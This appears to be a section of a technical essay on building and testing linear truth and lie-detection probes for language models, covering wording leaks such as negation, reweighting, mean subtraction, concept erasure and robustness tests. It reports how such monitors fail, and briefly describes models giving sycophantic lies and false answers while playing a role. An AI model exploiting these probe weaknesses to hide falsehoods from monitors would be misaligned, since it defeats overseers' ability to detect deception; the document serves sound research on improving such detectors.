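Removing a leak from a dataset matters only if it changes what probes learn. To test whether it does, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write new answer pairs in which a probe relying on wording would pick the false answer. The true answers are plain affirmative statements of 7 to 10 words. The false ones have 13 to 18 words, open with a negation, and contain two or three negation words and one hedge. One begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". A second model and the researchers then checked the pairs, and 131 remained.

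For a comparison without deliberate cues, the team also made 131 pairs for ordinary open questions and told the model to ignore style. They trained logistic regressions on last-layer activations from six language models, averaged over all tokens, using three training sets: all of TruthfulQA, a random 476 pairs, and the pruned 476. Scores are the share of pairs judged correctly, so guessing would give 0.5.

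| Probed model | Reversed cues: all 790 | Reversed: random 476 | Reversed: pruned 476 | Ordinary: all 790 | Ordinary: pruned 476 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.267 | 0.242 | 0.450 | 0.634 | 0.611 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.427 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.641 | 0.618 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.435 | 0.332 | 0.580 | 0.611 | 0.672 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.473 | 0.513 | 0.519 | 0.679 | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.588 | 0.492 | 0.573 | 0.611 | 0.588 |
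| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.588 | 0.444 | 0.634 | 0.664 | 0.634 |
| *Six features only* | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.595 | 0.679 |

With reversed cues, pruning clearly helped the probes on Llama, SmolLM2 and Phi. The comparison with random subsets rules out the smaller training set as the reason. The changes for the three Qwen models were within the noise. Two of three further classifiers, all built on text encoders, improved significantly. On ordinary questions, no activation probe changed significantly.

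The improved Llama probe still does not detect truth. Its score of 0.450 means it got 59 of 131 pairs right, while random guessing would get about 65. The shortfall is within the margin of error, so the repair took the probe from reliably wrong to roughly chance.

The contorted false answers may account for part of the low scores, since a small model can easily misread a double negation. But that difficulty was the same whichever set the probe was trained on, so it can't explain the gains from pruning.

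The six-feature classifier failed on every reversed pair, even after training on the pruned set. The test depends only on which answer in a pair scores higher, and the reversed answers are so extreme that even a slight remaining preference for negation, hedging or length makes the classifier pick the wrong one every time. A leak that is small on typical answers, with an AUROC of 0.528, can therefore still decide the outcome on unusual ones.

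The ordinary questions are a weaker test than they appear. The pruned six-feature classifier scored 0.679 on them, higher than any activation probe trained on the pruned set. Wording evidently predicts truth in those answers too, although the model was told to ignore style.

### Subsampling and reweighting

If the audit finds one dominant feature, simpler methods than pruning will do. Take the earlier example of 100 true and 100 false items, where "not" occurs in 50 of the true ones and 20 of the false ones. There are several ways to balance it:

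| Method | True, "not" | True, no "not" | False, "not" | False, no "not" | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave as is | 50 | 50 | 20 | 80 | 200 |
| Subsample to equal shares | 20 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 140 |
| Subsample to equal cells | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Reweight (weight per item) | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.625 | about 156 |

Subsampling to equal shares removes the leak and keeps 140 items, but only 29% of them contain "not". A difference-of-means probe trained on them would still contain a large match component, because that component cancels only when half of the items are negated. In Vicidomini's small Qwen model, 29% is just outside the range in which such a probe would rank both polarities correctly. Subsampling to equal cells removes both the leak and the match component, but keeps only 80 items.

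Pruning TruthfulQA has the same limitation as equal shares. Negation words are more than three times as common in its true answers as in its false ones, and the algorithm mostly removes pairs with a negated true answer, so negation becomes rarer overall. If negation ended up in 15% of the answers in each class, the match component would keep 70% of its size in a purely affirmative set. This may be another reason pruning did not bring every probe above chance.

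Reweighting keeps all the items but weights them so that the four cells have equal total weight. This adds noise, since the 20 false items with "not" now count as much as 50. Effective size is usually measured as (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), which here is 40,000 / 256 ≈ 156. That is nearly twice the number of items left after subsampling to equal cells. Duplicating items from the small cells has the same effect as weighting them.

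Weighting examples works as intended for the difference of class means because it changes the averages, but it can fail for logistic regression. When a logistic regression probe can fit its training data perfectly, a long training run settles on the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. That boundary depends on where the nearest examples lie, so multiplying an example's error by 2.5 doesn't move it. A strong penalty on large probe coefficients, or stopping training early, keeps the weighting effective. Subsampling is safer here because it removes examples, which can move the boundary.

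Schuster and colleagues reweighted FEVER phrase by phrase, which extends the idea to many features at once. Their method has the same weakness when the classifier can fit every training example.

Neither weighting nor subsampling can supply a combination of word and label that the dataset lacks. For example, "nothing" occurs in 61 true TruthfulQA answers and no false ones. The options are to drop all 61 pairs, or to count "nothing" together with the other negations and accept that a probe might distinguish it from them.

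Dropping a single answer from paired data breaks up its pair, so answers have to be dropped in pairs. For one yes-or-no feature, one can balance the dataset by counting the pairs in which only the true answer has the feature and the pairs in which only the false answer has it, then dropping pairs at random from the larger group until the two are equal. Pairs in which both answers have the feature, or neither does, don't affect the balance.

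### The cost of rewriting items

Rewriting avoids these losses if someone can check the rewritten items. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) builds its pairs from public datasets by changing only the words that decide the label, so every other word occurs equally often in true and false items. Both versions of an item also stay on the same side of any split.

Avoiding negation is easy when a single name decides whether a statement is true, as in "Paris is in France". It is harder for answers about misconceptions. "Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis" could become "Cracking your knuckles is harmless", but that is a stronger claim and needs its own evidence.

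The reversed-cue test gives an idea of how much checking and discarding generated answers can require. Namjoo and colleagues kept 131 of 240 generated pairs, not counting two batches they discarded while revising the instructions. In the early batches, the model often added a negation that made the false answer true. An automatic check flagged 40 of the 111 surviving pairs written after the revision because the restyled false answer no longer made quite the same claim as the plain version. The researchers kept those 40 pairs after checking the labels against written sources. Pruning avoids this work because it uses only original answers whose labels people have already checked.

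### Subtracting the mean of each group

Repairing the activations keeps every item and needs no new text. The simplest method is to subtract from each activation the average of its group. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* did this for groups with "yes" and "no" endings, but the groups can also be statements with and without "not".

How much truth does this remove along with the wording? In the earlier formula, the difference of class means was a truth part t plus a wording part (a − b)·v, where a and b are the shares of true and false items that contain "not". After subtracting the group means, it becomes

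w = (1 − r²)·t,

where r is the correlation between negation and truth. The wording part has gone completely. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, r² is about 0.10, so the probe keeps 90% of its truth part. But if "not" occurs in all the false items and none of the true ones, r² is 1 and nothing remains. The group averages then contain the whole difference between true and false, and subtracting them deletes it.

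For questions answered both ways, the result depends only on q, the share of questions whose right answer is "yes". The part of the truth signal that survives is 4q(1 − q):

| Right answer is "yes" | Truth signal left |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 62% (as in BoolQ) | 94% |
| 80% (as in MS MARCO) | 64% |
| 99% | 4% |
| 100% | 0% |

*Discovering Latent Knowledge* balanced the labels of its ten datasets beforehand, so this loss did not arise. In practice, the loss may be unavoidable. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that someone looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless examples. They trained probes without labels on sets in which 99% or 100% of the examples were harmless, and found that this imbalance significantly hurt performance. If the labels are known, subsampling or weighting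 the examples before the subtraction prevents the loss.

Subtraction also leaves the match direction in place. Some negated statements have a match and others don't, and subtracting their common average doesn't remove that difference. Subtraction therefore doesn't correct the effect of a mostly affirmative training set on the probe.

### Features that survive the subtraction

The subtraction was devised for contrast-consistent search (CCS), which answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average across five models from 2022 or earlier. The models' own answers, adjusted to use both options equally often, scored 67.2%, and logistic regression trained on labels scored 83.7%.

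Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that nothing in this method singles out truth. Take any yes-or-no property h of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, with h equal to 1 or 0. A probe whose outputs for the two versions of the question are p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a CCS loss of

(1 − h − (1 − h))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

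which is the best possible. The proof doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can compute h, or that training will find it, so they also ran experiments.

In one experiment, researchers randomly ended half of the film-review prompts with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". As usual, they then subtracted the mean of the "positive" versions from each "positive" version, and did the same for the "negative" versions. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained without labels fell to chance at classifying the reviews' sentiment. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

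This is puzzling at first, because both versions of a prompt end with the same word, and so the word should cancel when one compares them. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* offers an explanation based on exclusive-or features like those that Marks found. In simplified form, let s be +1 for the "positive" version and −1 for the "negative" one, let f be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let τ be +1 for a true version and −1 for a false one. Write an activation as

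x = s·e + f·v + τ·t + s·f·u.

Subtracting the group means removes s·e, and subtracting one version from the other cancels f·v. This leaves 2τ·t + 2f·u, where τ is the value for the "positive" version. If u is longer than t, the prompts differ most in the irrelevant word.

*Cluster-norm* finds the groups automatically. It averages the two activations of each pair, which cancels truth and the answer word but keeps f·v. It then clusters the pairs by these averages and subtracts the means within each cluster, which removes f·u as well. On Mistral-7B with random words added, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77, and that of a simpler method that takes the direction of greatest variation from 0.51 to 0.81.

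More natural distractions cause the same trouble. When Farquhar and colleagues added the opinion of a character called Alice to each review, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. They note that the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. On TruthfulQA, they added no distraction, but CCS became more accurate when they told the model to take each question literally.

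This problem persists in newer models. Canavan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on political statements with two uncorrelated labels, one for accuracy and one for political leaning. Most methods found political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy.

The objection is much weaker for a probe trained with labels. A random word doesn't predict the label, so training should give it little weight. In the experiment with Mistral-7B, logistic regression scored 0.94 with the distracting words still present. The greater risk comes from features that remain after the subtraction and correlate with the label.

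Replacing "not" with a meaningless string is an easy way to check whether a probe trained this way responds to the meaning of "not" or only to the extra word. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) did this in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, using "ttt" in pairs of harmful and harmless statements. In models that had separated the pairs consistently, the separation got worse, as it should if the probe had depended on the negation.

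### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure generalizes subtracting group means. It aims to change the activations so that no linear classifier can predict a property, such as the presence of "not", better than a constant guess. This holds if and only if the average activation is the same with and without the property.

*LEACE* (2023) derives the smallest change that achieves this. If z is 1 for items with "not" and 0 for the others, and z̄ is its average, the formula for a two-valued property simplifies to

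x′ = x − (μ_not − μ_without)·(z − z̄).

This is the same as subtracting each group's mean and adding back the overall mean. When the property z is unknown for new items, another version of the method rescales the activations so that all directions vary equally, then removes a single direction from every activation. For negation, z is usually clear from the text, so the simple subtraction is enough.

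Erasure has a side effect when the property correlates with the label. In the example with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the four kinds of statement end up at these positions along the truth direction:

| | With "not" | Without "not" |
|---|---|---|
| True | +0.29 | +0.62 |
| False | −0.71 | −0.38 |

Negation no longer predicts anything overall, but among both true and false statements, those with "not" now score lower. The gap between a true negated statement and a false affirmative one has shrunk from 1 to 0.67, so noise will more often reverse their order.

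He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose negation were invisible to a linear classifier within each label, so that all true statements had the average m_T and all false ones m_F, with or without "not". If a share p of the negated statements and a share q of the affirmative ones are true, the averages of the two groups differ by

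(p − q)·(m_T − m_F).

Negation is also undetectable overall only if this is zero. That happens either when negation and truth are uncorrelated (p = q), or when the true and false averages are equal, in which case the linear truth signal is gone.

They therefore recommend erasing the property within each label and leaving the overall correlation alone. Their tests used images. In chest X-rays, for example, the presence of a chest tube correlates strongly with a diagnosis of collapsed lung. Erasing the tube information in the ordinary way made the diagnosis harder to read, and erasing it within each label recovered most of the loss for linear classifiers.

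For a truth probe, erasing negation within each label would remove both the polarity direction v and the match direction u. The average difference between affirmative and negated statements is 2v + 2u among true statements and 2v − 2u among false ones, so removing both differences removes v and u. The difference of class means also cancels v and u, without erasure, if one averages each of the four combinations of label and polarity separately and weights them equally. Both methods need examples of all four combinations.

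Equal averages prevent only linear classifiers from detecting the property, which is why Levinstein and Herrmann's neural networks could still detect negation after the subtraction. The guarantee also covers only the data used to compute the averages, so even a linear classifier may still detect the property in new statements.

### Debiasing the model leaves negation readable

One might hope to avoid all this by probing a model that has learned not to rely on negation. Several methods train a model this way with the help of a second, weaker model that picks up the shortcut. One of them, debiased focal loss, multiplies each example's error by

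(1 − p_b)^γ,

where p_b is the probability that the weak model gives to the right label, and γ sets the strength. With γ = 2, an example that the weak model gets right with 90% confidence counts for 0.01, and one to which it gives 30% counts for 0.49. The main model thus learns mostly from examples where the shortcut fails.

Mendelson and Belinkov trained BERT with such methods and then measured how easily a linear probe could tell whether a claim contained a negation word. Besides accuracy, they used compression, the number of bits needed to transmit the answers without the probe divided by the number needed with its help. A higher value means the information is easier to extract. For FEVER, they found:

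| Model | Accuracy on the symmetric test | Compression for negation words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT as pretrained | – | 1.64 |
| After ordinary training | 56.0% | 2.97 |
| Confidence regularization | 56.2% | 3.03 |
| Debiased focal loss, weak model sees only the claim | 62.1% | 3.04 |
| Debiased focal loss, weak model is a small BERT | 62.2% | 3.31 |

The most accurate model on the symmetric test was also the easiest to read negation from. All seven debiased models had higher compression than the ordinary one, though some of the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. On SNLI, compression clearly rose with every method. On MNLI, it rose slightly, even for some models that did no better on the harder test.

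They also varied γ from 1 to 4 for a different shortcut, based on words shared between the two sentences. The stronger the debiasing, the easier the shared words were to detect. This trend is better evidence of a causal link than the comparison between methods, which used six to eight models per dataset.

The result is consistent with successful debiasing. A model has to represent "not" to judge a negated claim correctly, as Joshi and colleagues argued, and Mendelson and Belinkov suggest that the extra information may help the model on unfamiliar data. But a probe is trained separately, on its own labels. If those labels correlate with negation, a probe on the debiased model can use negation as a shortcut at least as easily as a probe on the original model, so it needs the same balanced training set.

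## Testing the trained probe on unfamiliar wording

A balanced training set protects a probe only against the cues its builder thought of. Testing on ordinary held-out items can't reveal the other cues. Namjoo and colleagues showed this with the reversed answer pairs they wrote for TruthfulQA, and *Structured but Silent* showed it with misleading requests.

Probes can also rely on cues unrelated to negation or question form. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on three datasets in which truth conflicts with another property: how likely the answer is, what a role-played character believes, or whether the answer obeys an instruction. In the third dataset, a user might ask for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the model answers either "(13)" or "[11]". Each of the eight probes failed on at least one dataset. The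 team also trained a ninth probe on simple facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions, and it passed all three.

The first test below takes the least work and needs no new data. The builder should freeze the probe's weights, layer and cut-off before running any of the tests, because a test used to choose the layer no longer gives an independent measure of how the probe handles unfamiliar wording.

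### Score each cell separately

A cell, such as the true negated statements, contains only one label, so it has an accuracy but no AUROC. An AUROC needs one cell of true items and one of false items. With two polarities, there are four such comparisons, and if the cells are equally large, the overall AUROC is their average. Two faulty probes look quite different when we list all four:

| Comparison | Probe that detects match | Probe whose scores drop sharply with "not" |
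|---|---|---|
| True affirmative against false affirmative | 1 | 1 |
| True negated against false negated | 0 | 1 |
| True affirmative against false negated | 0.5 | 1 |
| True negated against false affirmative | 0.5 | 0 |
| *Overall AUROC* | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The first probe needs a later layer or more negated training statements. The second separates true from false statements perfectly within each polarity and needs only a different cut-off for negated statements, despite its mediocre overall AUROC of 0.75. A probe that scores near 0.5 within one polarity does not usefully separate true from false statements of that polarity.

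Probes should be tested on other opposites as well as negation. Garg trained a text-only classifier on statements of the form "x is larger than y" and tested it on "x is smaller than y". It got every statement wrong, presumably because it relied on the size of the first number, which now predicted the opposite label. On the same test, Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probes scored 7% for LLaMA-2-13B and 55% for the 70B model. The 13B probe therefore behaved almost exactly like a rule based on wording. The 70B probe did not, but it was barely better than guessing. Running the text-only baseline on each transfer test shows when a probe's results match those of a wording rule.

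### Hold out whole topics

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens tested probes on each of six topics after removing every statement about that topic, such as cities, from the training data. They then averaged the accuracies across topics. This procedure is stricter than keeping all items about one fact in the same fold, which still allows the probe to train on other facts about the test topic.

Probe scores can fall sharply when the test data come from a different source. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones. When they trained and tested on separate TruthfulQA questions, AUROCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on another scored between 0.39 and 0.66. Negation words favor "true" in TruthfulQA and "false" in FEVER, two of the five datasets, so opposite shortcuts may explain some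 of the scores below 0.5. Training on several datasets raised the range to 0.73–0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports better transfer in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as definitions, logic or ethics, worked well on the other four. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model gave up its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, which shows that a common direction exists. But because its training data included every kind, we can't tell from this result how it would do on a new one.

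*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) gives two possible reasons why a probe that detects made-up answers fails to transfer to a new dataset. The datasets may contain different kinds of error, or they may differ in templates, formatting and labeling. Rewriting one topic's items in the other's template would help to distinguish these causes. A modest amount of data from the new dataset improves transfer somewhat. With 500 examples, the average AUROC for Mistral-7B rose above 0.70.

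Comparing the directions of two probes is a poor substitute for running the test. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that most pairs of probes from different tasks were nearly perpendicular, and that only closely aligned probes transferred. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, however, the ordinary cosine between two probes accounted for only 56% of the variation in transfer, while a cosine that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary accounted for 98%. That second measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements, so computing it requires the same activations as running the test.

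### Change the negation word

A probe trained with "not" may not cope with other ways of denying something. The best recent inventory of these is by Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*. Their work concerns how language models handle negation, and they did not test any truth probes. They collected 214 negation cues and searched for them in Wikipedia:

| Kind of cue | Number of cues | Most frequent | A test statement of this kind |
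|---|---|---|---|
| Affixal (part of a word, as in "unhappy") | 167 | "unable", 10% | It is untrue that Paris is in Spain. |
| Single-word | 36 | "not", 42% | It is not true that Paris is in Spain. |
| Multi-word | 11 | "rather than", 31% | It is by no means true that Paris is in Spain. |

Tan and Blanco further trained several models to predict from one sentence whether the next would contain a negation. They used the same number of examples for each kind of cue, then tested the models on questions about negated text. BERT-large improved from 46.8% to 50.1% after training on affixal cues, to 48.9% after multi-word cues, and to 48.3% after single-word cues. Affixal training helped more than single-word training even on questions with single-word cues (51.3% against 49.7%). The gains are small, BERT-large is an old model, and the newer models in the study had at most 3 billion parameters.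 Still, the results suggest that training on "not" is not the best way to prepare a model for negation in general. This may be because affixal cues are more varied, with none as dominant as "not" is among single-word cues.

For a truth probe, the frame "It is ... that Paris is in Spain" changes only the cue, and "It is true that" is the affirmative version. The city and country should match in half the statements with each cue. If the AUROC is near 1 with "not true" and near 0 with "untrue", the probe is detecting whether the city and country match in the "untrue" statements. Either the model applies the prefix "un-" only in later layers, or the probe has learned something specific to "not". Training a new probe on the "untrue" statements at the same layer distinguishes these explanations. Its training set must also include affirmative statements, so that the probe can't score well from the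 match alone.

Natural sentences are harder to convert. Someone who is not happy is not necessarily unhappy, and "no longer" implies that something used to be the case, so the label of each rewritten statement needs rechecking. Affixal negations are also hard to find automatically, because a search for the prefix "a-" picks up "attention" along with "atypical".

### Move from statements to questions and dialogue

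Changing the format is a harder test, but Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on statements transferred to questions with answers attached. An instruction in the prompt can change the truth direction, but its exact wording may matter less. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model to judge a statement, they found closely aligned truth directions across different wordings of the request. Replacing the final colon with a full stop also gave consistent results in the layers where truth became readable.

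Ichmoukhamedov and Martens had more trouble with dialogue, where their probes failed if the conversation continued after the lie. They turned 5,202 labeled statements into conversations in three short formats, each ending with the assistant saying something true or false, then made longer versions by adding unrelated small talk. Training on one of the short formats instead of bare statements did not solve the problem for either Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Ministral-8B. Ending every conversation with the same request to look for lies largely restored performance in all three formats, but slightly lowered accuracy when probes trained on some short formats were tested on others.

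The probe's failure on long conversations reflects where it is applied more than what the model represents. Information flows only forward, so the activation at the last token of a lie is the same whatever follows it, and a probe applied there gives exactly the score it would give in the short conversation. However, someone monitoring real conversations may not know which token to use.

The good results also depend on a correction that is hard to make in practice. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted the average activation for each format and topic, which removes any shift in the scores, so they tested only the probe's direction. A single conversation doesn't provide such an average. Even with many conversations, the average is a fair zero point only if about half of them contain a lie.

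Reading the right token does not help with text that comes before the claim. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B with yes/no questions. They paired each question with both answers and balanced the right answers between "yes" and "no". Their first probe reversed when the user announced "opposite day" and the model played along, so they added opposite-day examples to the training data.

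They then gave the model a scripted conversation in which it had supposedly made mystical claims about chakras and described itself as a god. The probe still worked on general science questions, but it scored false answers above true ones on questions about chakras. A conversation about the model's own consciousness had the same effect. Science fiction stories, which the model could recognize as fiction, had a much smaller effect.

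A leak in the wording can't easily explain this, because the same probe kept working on other questions in the same conversation. The model's own answers changed too. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role. The probe may be detecting what counts as the right answer in that role, which would make it a poor lie detector even with well-balanced wording. A dialogue test has to include questions about the topic of the conversation, since this probe would have passed a test with only general questions.

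The conversation can also leak the label. von Klinski and colleagues collected true answers under an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones under prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther", so a probe could identify the false answers from the prompt alone. In a fairer version, they put true and false answers under the same persona prompt. Many of the earlier probes failed, particularly in this version. Any dialogue test should pair each context with both a true and a false answer.

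### Paraphrase or corrupt the wording

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements in ways that should preserve their meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, rewrote statements in the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translated them into French and Spanish. They also negated statements and reversed the labels.

They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

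PPL = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln P(uᵢ | u₁, ..., uᵢ₋₁)).

Here P is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a random choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

Across ten models and four datasets, true and false statements generally became harder to separate as perplexity rose. The three methods were a linear probe, a small neural network probe, and P(True), which uses the probability of the model's answer when it is asked whether the statement is true. With Llama 3.1 8B on simple statements, all three started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 and declined as perplexity rose.

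Haller and colleagues attribute the decline to the model's knowledge, not the probe. They trained new probes on each altered version, so the probes did not have to transfer from clean text. P(True), which uses no probe, also declined, somewhat more steeply than the probes did. The decline was about as steep on exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. The results on negation also support their reading. Negation did not hurt the neural probe once that probe had been trained on negated statements, which suggests that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found came from their probes.

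This is good evidence against a simple failure of transfer, but I would not conclude that the model's knowledge is brittle. A typo in "Krasnodar" may leave the model unsure which city the statement is about, even if it knows where Krasnodar is. Translation lowered the AUROC without noticeably raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. The results for larger models are also hard to explain by a loss of knowledge, which should make both the neural probe and P(True) worse. The probe's separation declined much more steeply in Llama 3.1 70B than in smaller versions, while P(True) declined slightly less as size increased. Perhaps the larger model recovers the meaning of damaged text, but not in a form that a probe can read at the last token.

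For any particular probe, three scores on the same altered statements narrow down the cause:

| Original probe | Probe retrained on altered text | Model's own answers | Most likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Works | Either | The original probe depends on the old wording |
| Fails | Fails | Right | Truth is not readable at that token and layer |
| Fails | Fails | Wrong | The model does not recognize or know the fact in this form |

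Ordinary paraphrases would be a more realistic test than typos. Haller and colleagues did not use them because it is hard to automate rewording that keeps the meaning but makes the text much less familiar, but a person can reword a hundred statements by hand. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained probes to distinguish models taught to answer correctly from copies taught to answer incorrectly. These probes classify models rather than the truth of statements, so the results are only analogous to those for truth probes. Their AUROCs were above 0.999, and for four of the five models they transferred almost perfectly from TruthfulQA to exam questions. On paraphrases of the original questions, the AUROC fell to near chance. A probe can therefore pass the topic test and still fail the paraphrase test.

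### Replace "not" with a meaningless string

The last test is the "ttt" substitution, which Sadiekh and colleagues tried on 16 models. They used 1,250 harmful and harmless statements, in pairs that differed by a negation. The word "not" occurred in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the harmless ones, so a rule based on it alone would score less than 53%.

Contrast-consistent probes were trained on every layer. The swap lowered scores only in the models whose probes had initially separated the two classes with at least 62.5% accuracy. Other replacements, including "moo", "432" and "////", gave the same pattern, most consistently in the larger models.

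The weaker models' probes scored near 50%, which left little room to fall, so the absence of a decline does not mean that they relied on a shortcut. Some of the decline in the other models may come from choosing layers for their high scores on one dataset, since those layers will tend to score lower on the next. Sadiekh and colleagues trained new probes on the "ttt" statements, so their experiment tests what the activations contain more than what an existing probe has learned.

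With a finished truth probe, the test is more direct. Take the negated statements, replace "not" with "ttt", keep the old labels and apply the probe unchanged. "Paris is ttt in Spain" then still counts as true. There are three informative outcomes:

- An AUROC near 0 means that the probe treats the statements as affirmative. The model has ignored the string, and the probe was using the meaning of "not".
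- An AUROC near 0.5 means that the probe can't tell the statements apart, perhaps because the model makes no sense of them.
- An AUROC near 1 means that "ttt" works as well as "not". The probe may respond to any extra word in that position, or the model may have guessed that a negation is missing.

Trying several strings and asking the model what the sentence means both help with the third outcome. This is the only test on which a good probe should score very poorly.

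### Reading one probe's results

Suppose someone trains a probe on the 800-item question set and scores it on the held-out folds. Each of the eight cells has 100 items, and all the numbers here are invented:

| Question form | Negation | True answers scored correctly | False answers scored correctly | AUROC within the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar | no | 97% | 96% | 0.99 |
| Polar | yes | 94% | 95% | 0.98 |
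| Open | no | 98% | 97% | 0.99 |
| Open | yes | **31%** | 99% | 0.93 |

The average accuracy of 88% can hide a failure in one cell, because a probe that was perfect in seven cells and always wrong in the eighth would average 87.5%. The 31% accuracy is based on 100 items, so it is uncertain by about 9 points either way, far too little to explain its gap from the average.

The failing cell holds items such as "Which country is Paris not in? Spain". The probe rejects most of these true answers, but also nearly all the false ones, such as "France". A probe that detected match would have accepted "France", so match can't explain the failure. The probe seems to classify almost any answer to a negated open question as false.

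The probe's AUROC for that row is 0.93, so true answers still usually score higher than false ones, even though most true answers fall below the cut-off. The AUROC has to be measured separately because the two accuracies in the row are compatible with any value from about 0.31 to 0.99. The builder can set a separate cut-off for negated open questions using fresh items, then check it on a rewording such as "Which country is Paris outside?" If the new cut-off fails on the rewording, the shift in scores was tied to the word "not".

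If the AUROC had been 0.5, no cut-off would have helped. The next step would have been to train a probe on negated open questions alone, at several layers, to find out whether any of them contains the information. Until one of these repairs works, nobody should use the probe on answers of this kind, however high its average score.
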